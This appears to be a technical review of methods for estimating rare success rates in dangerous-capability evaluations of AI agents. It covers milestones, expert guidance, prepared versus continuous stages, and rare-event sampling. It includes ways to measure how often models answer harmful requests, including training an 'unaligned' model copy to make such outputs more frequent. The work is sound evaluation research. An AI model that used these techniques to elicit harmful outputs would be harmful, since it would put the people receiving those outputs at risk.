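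"Agent script" has a higher expert score, 0.8%, although the agent solves it in only 3% of runs. Ranking these two tasks by expert score therefore puts them in the wrong order. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the tasks in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the whole set, the rank correlation with the outcome-based rates is 0.06 for the expert scores and 0.95 for the milestone means.

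Expert best-of-N underestimates the success rate on every task except possibly "Agent script", where its score lies inside the 95% interval for the outcome-based rate (0.6% to 8.5%). This exception would fit the theory, which predicts smaller errors where the steps are hard, because the agents did worst on this task. One task with three successes isn't enough to confirm the prediction, but the other nine tasks don't contradict it, because the agents solved them much more often.

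The averages leave out failed guided runs, and Højmark and colleagues do not give the number of failures per task. Every task has a score, so at least one of its three guided runs succeeded. Counting the failures as zero would therefore reduce a score by at most two-thirds. This would make the underestimates worse, so the exclusion can't explain them.

The number of outputs the expert chose from at each step also differs, at 10 in the post and 16 in the paper, although the expert scores are identical. The post's expert score of 98.4% for "Double then double" supports 10. If all ten outputs make progress at each of eight steps, the Expert Completion Ratio with its 1/50 prior is (10.02/10.04)⁸, or 98.4%. With 16 outputs it would be 99.0%.

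The number affects how often a guided run gets stuck, though not the score of an output that ranks first either way. At a step where 5% of outputs make progress, a list of 10 contains at least one of them 40% of the time, and a list of 16 does 56% of the time. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which number was used.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

The results for the replacement method appear in the post but not in the September version of the paper. The Expert Completion Ratio differs from the outcome-based rates by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N. Its rank correlation with those rates is 0.77. For "Double then double", it gives 98.4%, and the measured rate is 96%.

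The comparison slightly favours the older method, expert best-of-N, because the researchers excluded its failures but counted an unfinished run as 0% in the new method's average. Even so, the new method was closer to the outcome-based rate on nine tasks, and both methods gave 0.8% on "Agent script".

It still underestimates on eight of the ten tasks. The worst case is again "Freon volume", where it estimates 23.9% and the measured rate is 91%. With only three guided runs, one unfinished run removes a third of the possible score, so chance may explain some of this gap.

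The new method also comes much closer to the strict rates, with an average difference of 8 points. This may be because experts who know the intended solution count an output as progress only if it follows that solution. The method would then miss other routes, as the milestone method does, even though it needs no list of milestones. The experiment can't test this explanation because it doesn't record what the experts rejected.

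Direct counting would have done better on these tasks with the same amount of computation. Three guided runs with ten outputs per step generate about as much text as 30 complete runs. A success rate estimated from 30 complete runs would typically differ by about 6 percentage points from the rate measured over 100, and no expert would have to read the outputs. The new method could only show an advantage on tasks where 30 complete runs would probably include no successes.

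### Success rates that were too high

Direct counting works on all ten tasks because 100 runs of each produced at least one success. The lowest strict rate is 1%, and the other nine are at least 20%. An evaluator following the DeepMind procedure with the same number of runs would have stopped at the first step, before using milestones or expert help. Højmark and colleagues explain that they chose tasks with higher success rates because measuring low ones takes so much computation, and they planned to test rarer successes later.

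The experiment provides little evidence about the main benefit milestones are meant to provide, which is lower variance when successes are rare. At a success rate of 56%, as estimated for "Freon volume", two equally hard milestones reduce the variance by only about 15%, compared with almost tenfold at a success rate of one in 400. The paper presents lower variance as an empirical result for both methods, but the researchers made only one milestone estimate per task, and they would have needed many to measure its variance. They support the claim for milestones with a proof and a simulation of ten million repetitions, in which each of two stages had a one in 20 chance of success. They give no similar proof for expert best-of-N.

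The bias could also be quite different when successes are rare. For the reasons given earlier, the milestone method could then do worse than it does here, and expert best-of-N could do better on a short task with hard steps. "Agent script" is the only task with a success rate near the relevant range, and its reference rates are based on one strict success and three outcome-based successes.

A proper test would take many runs but would be feasible for short tasks. Measuring a success rate of one in a thousand to within 50% takes about 4,000 complete runs, or 40 times as many as Højmark and colleagues made per task. Short text tasks such as "Double then double" can be run that many times, but the evaluator would have to make them hard enough that the agent nearly always fails. The evaluator should also repeat the milestone procedure with fresh pools of starting states, since one unlucky pool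 produced the outlier.

Realistic dangerous tasks would probably fit the milestone method less well than these ten. In the post, Højmark and colleagues looked at public tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and concluded that most do not divide easily into milestones. One task is to build a website for playing hexagonal chess, which the agent could do with many different frameworks and designs. The DeepMind researchers also had trouble with a task about a computer worm, because the right milestones depended on how the language model that the worm queries behaves.

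### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer agents. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cited the underestimation in October 2026 but did not rerun the tasks. Four of the original researchers went on to write *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which instead predicts benchmark scores from data such as a model's release date. The original paper recommended weighted ensemble sampling, a form of splitting. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to generated text rather than agent tasks.

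The bias could have grown or shrunk since 2024. A current agent would probably submit its intermediate answers, which would remove one source of missed successes, but it would also be better at finding shortcuts and recovering from mistakes, which would add others. Current agents would probably solve most of the ten original tasks nearly every time, so repeating the experiment would require harder tasks.

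## Experiment: do separate stages predict the whole run?

The ten-task experiment started most later stages from states the agent had reached itself, so it provides little evidence about the prepared states that the DeepMind researchers used. Several benchmarks from 2026 provide some of this evidence. In them, the same agents attempted single stages from correct starting points and also the continuous task, where each stage starts from whatever the agent left behind.

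### Fixing bugs on inherited code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of three to five bugs whose fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. It tests seven language models, each with three ways of managing a long conversation. In the separate condition, the agent attempts each bug in a repository that already contains the correct human fixes for the earlier ones. In the continuous condition, the repository contains the agent's own earlier fixes, right or wrong.

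On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Keeping the conversation as well as the code from one bug to the next made almost no difference (36.9%). The later bugs were not harder in themselves. GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from correct code, but 63%, 41% and 28% when it started from its own.

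For the agents that kept their full conversation history, Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in the continuous condition. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same system had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to the inherited code, but chance must explain some of them, because an agent with a 50% chance of fixing a bug in either condition will often pass one attempt and fail the other. The drop in the average success rates is better evidence that inherited code does harm.

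The harm usually came from earlier fixes that changed too little. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, such omissions outnumbered excessive changes by about nine to one. In one chain, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent's later fix was correct.

### Success on single bugs and on whole chains

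The 58.9% and 36.5% figures are averages over single bugs, not milestone estimates or end-to-end success rates. The 36.5% includes bugs that the agent attempted after failing an earlier one, which a stage success rate would leave out.

The same results also show roughly how well separate stages predict the whole run. The agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains in the separate condition and 17.0% in the continuous condition. The separate attempts don't affect one another, so the 20.0% estimates the product of the stage success rates, averaged over chains. Prepared states therefore overestimated whole-chain success by a factor of only about 1.2. Whole-chain success was lower in the continuous condition for 17 of the 21 combinations of model and conversation method, the same for two and higher for two. All 21 used the same 100 chains, so they are not independent tests.

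The gap is much smaller for whole chains because most of the drop in bug fixes occurs in chains that the agent has already failed. GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug in 28% of continuous runs and completed about 23% of chains, so when it had failed at least one of the first two bugs, it fixed the third less than 10% of the time. These cases lower the per-bug average but do not affect a milestone estimate.

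The gap may not stay small when successes are rare. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs when it started from correct code. Nearly all the chains also have only three bugs, so errors have few chances to accumulate.

The selection also makes it unsafe to multiply average success rates across positions. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the averages at the three positions gives 33%, but the model fixed every bug separately in only 24% of chains. The selection rule probably contributes to this difference, because it removes chains with two hard bugs and keeps chains with one, which spreads the hard bugs over more chains. An evaluator should multiply the rates within each task first and then average over tasks.

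### Scores that are not success rates

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. It divides the development history of seven open-source repositories into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes with one functional goal. Agents scored above 80% when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from correct code. When they attempted the milestones continuously, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% separately and 21.1% continuously.

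These scores measure partial progress. Each is the harmonic mean of the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass and the share of its changes to test results that are improvements. An agent that always makes 16 of a milestone's 17 required tests pass without breaking anything scores 97%, but its success rate on that milestone is zero. Under the strict criterion, which requires every relevant test to pass, the best agent completed 13.37% of milestones in the continuous condition.

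Multiplying the separate scores would therefore not give a probability. The milestones also form a dependency graph in which some can come in any order, so a single fixed chain would misrepresent them. The 38.03% is an average over milestones, while the end-to-end success rate would be the share of runs that complete every milestone in a repository.

The experiment shows how inherited states get worse. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady pace, but faults in older features accumulated faster than the agents repaired them. Continuous work also had an advantage. In the middle of a sequence, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. Starting each milestone from a prepared state removes both the inherited faults and this knowledge of the code.

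### Other differences between a stage and a full run

An agent may also do worse in a full run for reasons other than inherited faults. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, from tracking flies in video to statistical tests. They also gave the agents all seven sets of instructions at once and asked for the complete analysis.

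Agents passed two of the stages, aligning the flies' paths and locating their body parts, less often in the full run than when they did each stage separately. The graders scored both stages independently of the earlier outputs, so errors from earlier stages can't explain the drop. The full run's longer instructions and longer working time are more likely causes. The size of the drop is uncertain because each agent had only three trials per task.

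A state can also look complete when it is not. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started agents from coding work that an earlier agent had declared finished but that failed the hidden tests. On one benchmark, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start, although the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the tests. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The agents mostly accepted the inherited work instead of checking it against the request.

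Many such states would pass a lenient milestone check, and an agent working continuously would then build on them. The drop may be larger or smaller with milestones, because these agents repeated the same task and started from another model's work instead of their own.

### The horizon residual

To compare stages with full runs on one scale, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, proposed the "horizon residual". It compares the milestone estimate, based on the success rate qᵢ of each stage from a prepared state, with the rate observed in complete runs:

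Γ = ln(P_predicted / P_observed), with P_predicted = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

A positive residual means the stages predict more success than the agent achieves. If an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time, the predicted success rate is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes the task in only 10% of runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, so the prediction is about four times too high.

When all the attempts are independent, the variance of the residual is approximately

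Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed)

where mᵢ is the number of attempts at stage i and m₀ is the number of complete runs. With 100 attempts at each of the four stages and 100 complete runs, the stages contribute 0.01 and the complete runs 0.09. The standard error is 0.32, and the 95% interval for the ratio of predicted to observed success runs from about 2.2 to 7.6. Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the error by resampling whole tasks, because stage attempts and complete runs on the same tasks are usually correlated.

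The formula divides by success rates, so the variance grows quickly as they approach zero. If the true end-to-end success rate is one in a thousand, 100 complete runs contribute a variance of about 10, which makes one standard error a factor of 24 in the ratio. Even this understates the uncertainty, because 90% of such experiments would contain no success, making the residual infinite. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 4,000 complete runs, which would also be enough to estimate the success rate directly.

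Even if no run succeeds, the results can show that a prediction is too high. If 100 complete runs all fail, the success rate is below 3% at 95% confidence. If the prediction was 41%, the residual must be at least 2.6, ignoring any error in the prediction. If the prediction was 0.1%, we would learn almost nothing from the same 100 failures.

If every stage is necessary, the residual is the sum of one term per stage, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the success rate at stage i in complete runs that have passed the earlier stages. In the example, terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 would mean that the success rates at the four stages were 65%, 49%, 44% and 72%, each down from 80%. The largest drop is at the third stage, but its cause may be a mistake in an earlier one. The later rates are also hard to measure, since only about 14 of 100 runs would reach the fourth stage.

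Peng and colleagues point out that neither SWE-Milestone nor ChainSWE combines its separate scores into such a prediction. ChainSWE's whole-chain figures still give a rough residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16. The residual depends on how the evaluator sets up the stages, including how much history the agent sees, whether it learns the goal of each stage, and what budget it gets. Two reasonable set-ups could give residuals with opposite signs.

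### When the stages predict too little

The residual can be strongly negative. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built simulated online services in which an agent solves up to 20 related subtasks, such as renewing an expired password token and then retrieving a record. They tested 19 models on each subtask alone and on the combined tasks. For two subtasks, the product of the separate success rates was 84.3% and the observed rate was 84.4%. For 20 subtasks, the product was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%, which gives a residual of −0.59.

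This comparison covers nine of the eleven services with full-length tasks. Wan and colleagues left out the other two because no model ever completed the full task there. Leaving them out raises the observed average, but the product would still underestimate the success rate if they were included. The observed rate across all eleven services was 60.9%, and the overall prediction would have been only 52% even if the product had been 100% on both excluded services.

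Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that the grader checks only the final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can skip some subtasks. Successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks. The second is that an agent that handles the early part of a service well tends to handle the later part well too. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The limits for clean sheets assume that an agent succeeds no more often in use than from prepared states, and either effect could make that assumption false.

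*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific image reconstruction, provides a smaller example. On 22 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 failed separate tests of both its plan and its program modules, yet it completed three of those tasks from start to finish. Passing the separate tests was evidently not necessary for success, but a milestone estimate based on them would have been zero for all three tasks.

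Other experiments fit a simple product of step success rates better. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analyzed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if each step succeeded independently with the same probability. But the geometric curve was fitted to complete runs, so it does not show that success rates measured on separate steps would have predicted the same decline.

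*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely. It cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of this difference may be because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

### A million nearly independent steps

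Measuring steps separately did help researchers plan a very long run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the system had to make every one correctly.

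The researchers first tested several models on randomly chosen moves, giving each model the correct position of the disks. They used the error rates to choose a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and to decide how much checking each move needed. For every move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

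1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table assumes that 0.2% of single answers are wrong.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻⁹¹² |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99.2% |

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success, calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough, and completed the puzzle without an error. One success is weak evidence about the overall success rate, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. The voting record supports the calculation in more detail, since the number of undecided moves fell roughly exponentially with each further round of votes, as predicted.

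Several features of the task made the steps nearly independent:

- Every prompt contained the same complete strategy, so the model never had to form or remember a plan.
- Each move used a new model call that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. No long conversation could build up.
- The position of the disks contained everything that mattered for the next move. A prepared state was therefore identical to the state in an error-free run.
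- The moves were similar in difficulty, and error rates stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.
- Voting corrected most errors before they could affect the next move. The system also discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong.

Success also required one exact sequence of moves, so the task had no alternative routes. It therefore avoided both the overestimate from clean states and the underestimate from missing routes. Few agent tasks on a real computer have these properties.

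Even here, errors were only approximately independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. A random sample can easily miss unusually hard moves. If there were ten among the million, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A single move that the model always gets wrong would reduce the chance of a perfect run to zero while barely changing the average error rate.

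### Two opposite biases

Milestone estimates from prepared states can be wrong in both directions.

| | Excluded routes | Clean prepared states |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Some successful runs skip, reorder or avoid the milestones | Stages start from better states than the agent reaches itself |
| Effect on the estimate | Too low | Too high |
| Example | APIFlow-Bench: 41.4% predicted, 74.4% observed (partly because of correlated success) | ChainSWE: 20.0% predicted, 17.0% observed |
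| Effect on a safety evaluation | The agent looks less capable than it is | The agent looks more capable than it is |

Let R be the probability that an unaided run passes every milestone in order, and p the end-to-end success rate. The relative error of the estimate then has two factors:

estimate / p = (estimate / R) × (R / p)

The factor R/p can't exceed 1, and it accounts for the underestimates on the ten tasks described earlier. Prepared states can raise the other factor, estimate/R, above 1 by making the stages easier, or lower it below 1 by removing helpful knowledge and breaking the correlation between stages.

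These errors can cancel. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 40% of the time from prepared states but only 20% of the time in its own runs. The milestone estimate is 2.56%, but the true value of R is 0.16%. If the agent also succeeds through an unlisted shortcut in another 2.4% of runs, p is 2.56% and the horizon residual is zero. Agreement on one task therefore does not show that the method will work on another, because on a similar task without the shortcut it would overestimate p by a factor of 16.

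Only complete runs can show which error is larger, and they give little evidence when successes are rare. For example, if the milestone estimate is 0.1%, 50 complete runs that all failed would not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

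## Experiment: rare-event sampling on language models

Milestone estimates miss every success that bypasses a milestone. Physicists who simulate rare events, such as two proteins binding, also calculate small probabilities from larger ones, but some of their methods do not require the event to follow a fixed route. In 2026, several research groups applied such methods to language models, mostly to estimate how often a model writes toxic text or answers a harmful request.

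### Weighted ensemble sampling

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 for simulations of proteins. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues adapted it to text that a language model generates from a fixed prompt. The method starts with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps:

1. The model extends every partial output by the same number of tokens, drawing them exactly as it normally would. The weights stay the same.
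2. Software sorts the partial outputs into groups by a progress signal, a measure meant to separate outputs that may end in the rare event from those that probably won't.
3. Each group gets a set number of places, roughly the same for every group. The software fills them by drawing from the group's members with replacement, favouring members in proportion to their weight. It then divides the group's total weight equally among the outputs drawn.

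A small group usually gets more places than it has members, so step 3 copies its members. A crowded group loses some members, and the remaining ones take over their weight. The estimate is the total weight of the completed outputs that show the event.

Suppose there are eight outputs and two groups, "promising" and "ordinary", with four places each.

| | Promising group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
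| First checkpoint, after sorting | 1 output of weight 1/8 | 7 outputs of weight 1/8 |
| First checkpoint, after redrawing | 4 outputs of weight 1/32 | 4 outputs of weight 7/32 |
| Second checkpoint, after sorting | 2 outputs of weight 1/32 | 2 outputs of weight 1/32 and 4 of weight 7/32 |
| Second checkpoint, after redrawing | 4 outputs of weight 1/64 | 4 outputs of weight 15/64 |
| Complete outputs | 1 shows the event | None shows the event |

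The weights add up to 1 at every stage, and the estimate is 1/64, or 1.6%. Eight independent outputs could only have given an estimate of zero or at least 12.5%.

The estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. Take a partial output of weight w in a group with total weight W and n places. Each draw picks it with probability w/W, and each copy gets a weight of W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is

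n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

Redrawing therefore leaves the weight of every partial output unchanged on average. The model also continues every copy as it normally would, so the final estimate equals the true probability on average.

Splitting with milestones, as Højmark and colleagues used it, drops every run that has not passed the current milestone. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes another splitting method, RESTART, which merges copies when they fall back below a level. Weighted ensemble sampling keeps some outputs from every group, so an output that looks unpromising until the last sentence can still count.

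### What a bad progress signal costs

A bad progress signal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose a group has 100 members of equal weight but only ten places, and only one member has any chance of reaching the event. The procedure drops that member 90% of the time and otherwise keeps it with at least ten times its former weight. The errors cancel over many repetitions, but a single run gives an estimate that is either far too low or far too high.

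Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N, the variance added by redrawing depends on how much the members of each group differ in their chance of reaching the event. If they all had the same chance, it wouldn't matter which ones the software copied. The ideal signal would be each member's chance, but nobody knows it, and at the start of the output it equals the probability that the evaluator wants to estimate.

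The score that defines the event, such as a toxicity rating, is a poor substitute when applied to the first few words of a story, which are usually harmless whether or not the story turns toxic later. Liu and colleagues therefore used the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, to group similar partial outputs early on, and switched to the toxicity rating at a later checkpoint.

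### Results on stories and harmful requests

The main test used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. An automatic classifier rated about one story in 80,000 as toxic when the opening had a girl find a huge cabinet. Each estimate used 14,336 stories. The table shows the best of the published signals and two poor ones. The gain is how many times more stories direct counting would need for the same variance. The last row follows from the binomial distribution.

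| Progress signal | Standard deviation, relative to the probability | Share of estimates that were zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity rating | 161% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity rating throughout | 386% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 565% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| None (direct counting) | 237% | 84% | 1 |

The best signal only about halved the number of stories needed (a gain of 2.16), and the poor signals did worse than direct counting. The 2.16 figure is uncertain because it comes from about 40 repetitions of a very skewed estimate and is the largest gain among several signals. The limit described earlier for many equally hard stages would allow a gain of about 7,000 if stories approached toxicity gradually and the signal tracked this perfectly.

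Direct counting with the same number of stories would usually find no toxic stories, while the method nearly always found some when it used the best signal. An evaluator would then have examples to read and a non-zero estimate, though any single estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

The published errors of 1% to 4% for the better signals are weak evidence of accuracy. They measure how far the average estimate is from a reference based on about a million stories. Only 13 of those stories were toxic, so the reference itself has a standard error of about 28%.

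Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gives harmful answers to requests it should refuse. The rates in the three categories they highlight were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so 1,024 answers sampled directly, the same number used for each estimate, would contain about 3 to 39 harmful ones. The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than two importance-sampling methods. But by a rough calculation, direct counting would have been at least as precise as the ensemble in two of the three categories.

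The weighted ensemble has a more distinctive advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, and rescored the stored outputs. The weighted ensemble with activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. The importance-sampling methods, which the researchers had tuned to the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low. This would matter for an agent if the evaluator realised after the runs that a different outcome also counts as success.

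### Iterative Unalignment

Importance sampling draws samples from a modified version of the model in which the event happens more often, then corrects the count for the change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes training a copy of the model to serve as the modified version. The original model stays unchanged, and the goal is still to estimate its success probability.

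The copy is trained to increase a surrogate, a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, so training requires no example of the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate can be that word's log-probability averaged over all positions. The training also penalises the copy for choosing tokens with probabilities that differ from the original's, and the penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

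The researchers then freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs from it and add up the importance weights of those that show the event, then divide by the total number of outputs. If the copy shows the event in 30% of outputs, and each of those outputs is ten million times as likely under the copy as under the original model, the estimate is 0.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 3 in 100 million.

Most of the tests measured how often a given token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. This probability can be estimated more simply, because the model assigns a probability to the target token at every position, even when it chooses another token. Adding these probabilities up to the token's first appearance, then averaging the sums over ordinary outputs, gives an unbiased estimate. If the token has a probability of one in a billion at each of 50 positions, the sum for that output is 5 × 10⁻⁸ even if the token never appears.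 Yang and colleagues used this shortcut only to check their own method, since it doesn't work for most events.

They measured how many outputs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct counting needs about 3/p outputs, in line with the rule of three. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the results were:

- On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, outputs of 50 tokens required about 1,100 samples from the copy or 92 million from the original. Including the cost of training the copy, the average gain was about 950-fold. It stayed above 800-fold at the stricter accuracy levels and for shorter outputs.
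- On Gemma 2, with about 2.6 billion parameters, outputs of 10 tokens required about 1,400 samples from the copy or 135 million from the original.

Across all tests on both models with events rarer than one in 10 million, the median gain including training was 5,670-fold at this accuracy.

Events that need several words are a little more like an agent's task. The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small with 10-token outputs. A cost gain below 1 means the method was less efficient than direct counting.

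| Event | Probability | Gain in samples | Gain in cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 12 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "people", in that order | 1 in 9,700 | 113 | 0.42 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196 | 11 |

The gains are much smaller than for single tokens, and for the more common events the training uses more compute than it saves. Allowing any order makes the problem harder, because the copy must make all six orders more likely by similar factors. The same difficulty would arise with an agent that can fix several bugs in any order.

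Two other methods for fixed prompts did less well on very rare events or weren't tested on them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's activations instead of training a copy. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting for harmful answers, including some with probabilities around one in 10,000, but finding the right alteration required examples of harmful text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches by repeatedly changing existing outputs. When Yang and colleagues tried this search on their token events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

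### Importance weights over long outputs

Importance weights can become unusable on long outputs because each one is a product with a factor for every token. Suppose these factors are independent, each with an average of 1 and a variance of v under the copy. After L tokens, the weight has a variance of

(1 + v)^L − 1

With v = 0.01, this is 0.64 after 50 tokens, about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens and more than 10⁴³ after 10,000. A small mismatch that is harmless in a sentence would ruin the estimate for an agent's transcript, which can have thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues found little loss between 10 and 50 tokens but tested nothing longer.

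Uneven coverage is harder to notice. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, split equally between routes A and B. The copy takes route A half the time and route B once in a million outputs. An evaluator who draws 128 outputs will almost certainly see only route A. All the weights will be equal, so the estimate will look stable, but it will be half the true value. If route B turns up once, its large weight will push the estimate to about 4,000 times the true value. The method is unbiased only because this rare overestimate balances all the underestimates.

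Yang and colleagues adjust the training according to how uneven the observed weights are, but they warn that this unevenness cannot reveal routes the copy never takes. Missing routes are therefore a problem here, as they are with milestones.

Angell and colleagues partly address the problem of long outputs by using the altered model only for the first tokens and then switching back to the original. After the switch every factor is 1, so the weight stops changing. An evaluator could alter an agent's first few decisions in the same way. This would help if an early choice, such as the plan, largely determines success, but much less if the agent also had to get through many hard steps later.

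### Chance in the prompt

The methods so far keep the prompt fixed and let the model's output vary. Other methods use a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt and estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt triggers the event.

Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to this question in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimate how often a given token becomes the model's top choice after a random input. Like the subset simulation described earlier, the method raises a threshold on the token's score step by step. It samples activations instead of text, using a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate is biased if that distribution is wrong.

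The experiment used small models with one to four layers and probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer the earlier method despite its larger bias.

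Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (September 2026) used subset simulation itself in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They turn a random list of numbers into a prompt, apply the method to those numbers and measure progress by the severity of the response, for example its length. The method needs only the model's prompts and responses, and they reported estimates from as few as 200 responses. The resulting probability applies only to this artificial collection of prompts, and they say it should not be read as a rate in real use.

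| Method | What varies | Access to the model | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Output | Outputs that can be resumed; activations for the best signal | Up to 8 billion parameters |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Output | Parameters and token probabilities | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompt | Activations | One to four layers |
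| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompt | Prompts and responses | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The end-to-end success rate is defined over an agent's repeated attempts at one task, so the randomness comes from the agent's outputs and the environment. The methods that vary the prompt estimate a different quantity, such as how often an agent would succeed across many wordings of a request.

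### Requirements for agent tasks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rare-event estimate of how often a language-model agent completes a task. In the nearest precedent, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied failures of agents that drove simulated cars or kept a simulated human body standing. One typical body-control agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers trained a predictor of failure on weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose difficult starting conditions. They then needed a median of 198 times fewer attempts to find a first failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer in standing.

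They also used importance weights to estimate the failure rates. They altered only the starting conditions, so each attempt's weight was a single factor, however long the attempt lasted. This keeps the weights from growing over long outputs, but it doesn't help when every run starts from the same state.

**Saving and restoring runs.** Copying a partial text is trivial, but copying an agent's run also means copying the machine it works on. Some systems for coding agents can now do this. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole file system and the conversation after each of the agent's turns, and can restart from any of these points in a new virtual machine. Each save stores only what has changed, and the copies can't affect one another. The system doesn't save the machine's memory, but it forbids background processes, so nothing important is lost.

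In *SPROUT*, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of tasks on one coding benchmark in a single attempt and 85.8% with restarts. The model chose where to restart after reading feedback on its failures, and it wrote a new first step for each branch, so the higher figure is not an unaided success rate. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to leave out this guidance and draw the restart points by the rules of the weighted ensemble.

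*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services. It also gives the agent a summary of its earlier attempts, which helps the agent succeed but changes the probability that the evaluator wants to measure.

Importance sampling requires the probability of every token the agent wrote, under both the original and the altered model. A company testing its own model can obtain these probabilities, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot. The weighted ensemble doesn't need them because it runs the agent unaltered.

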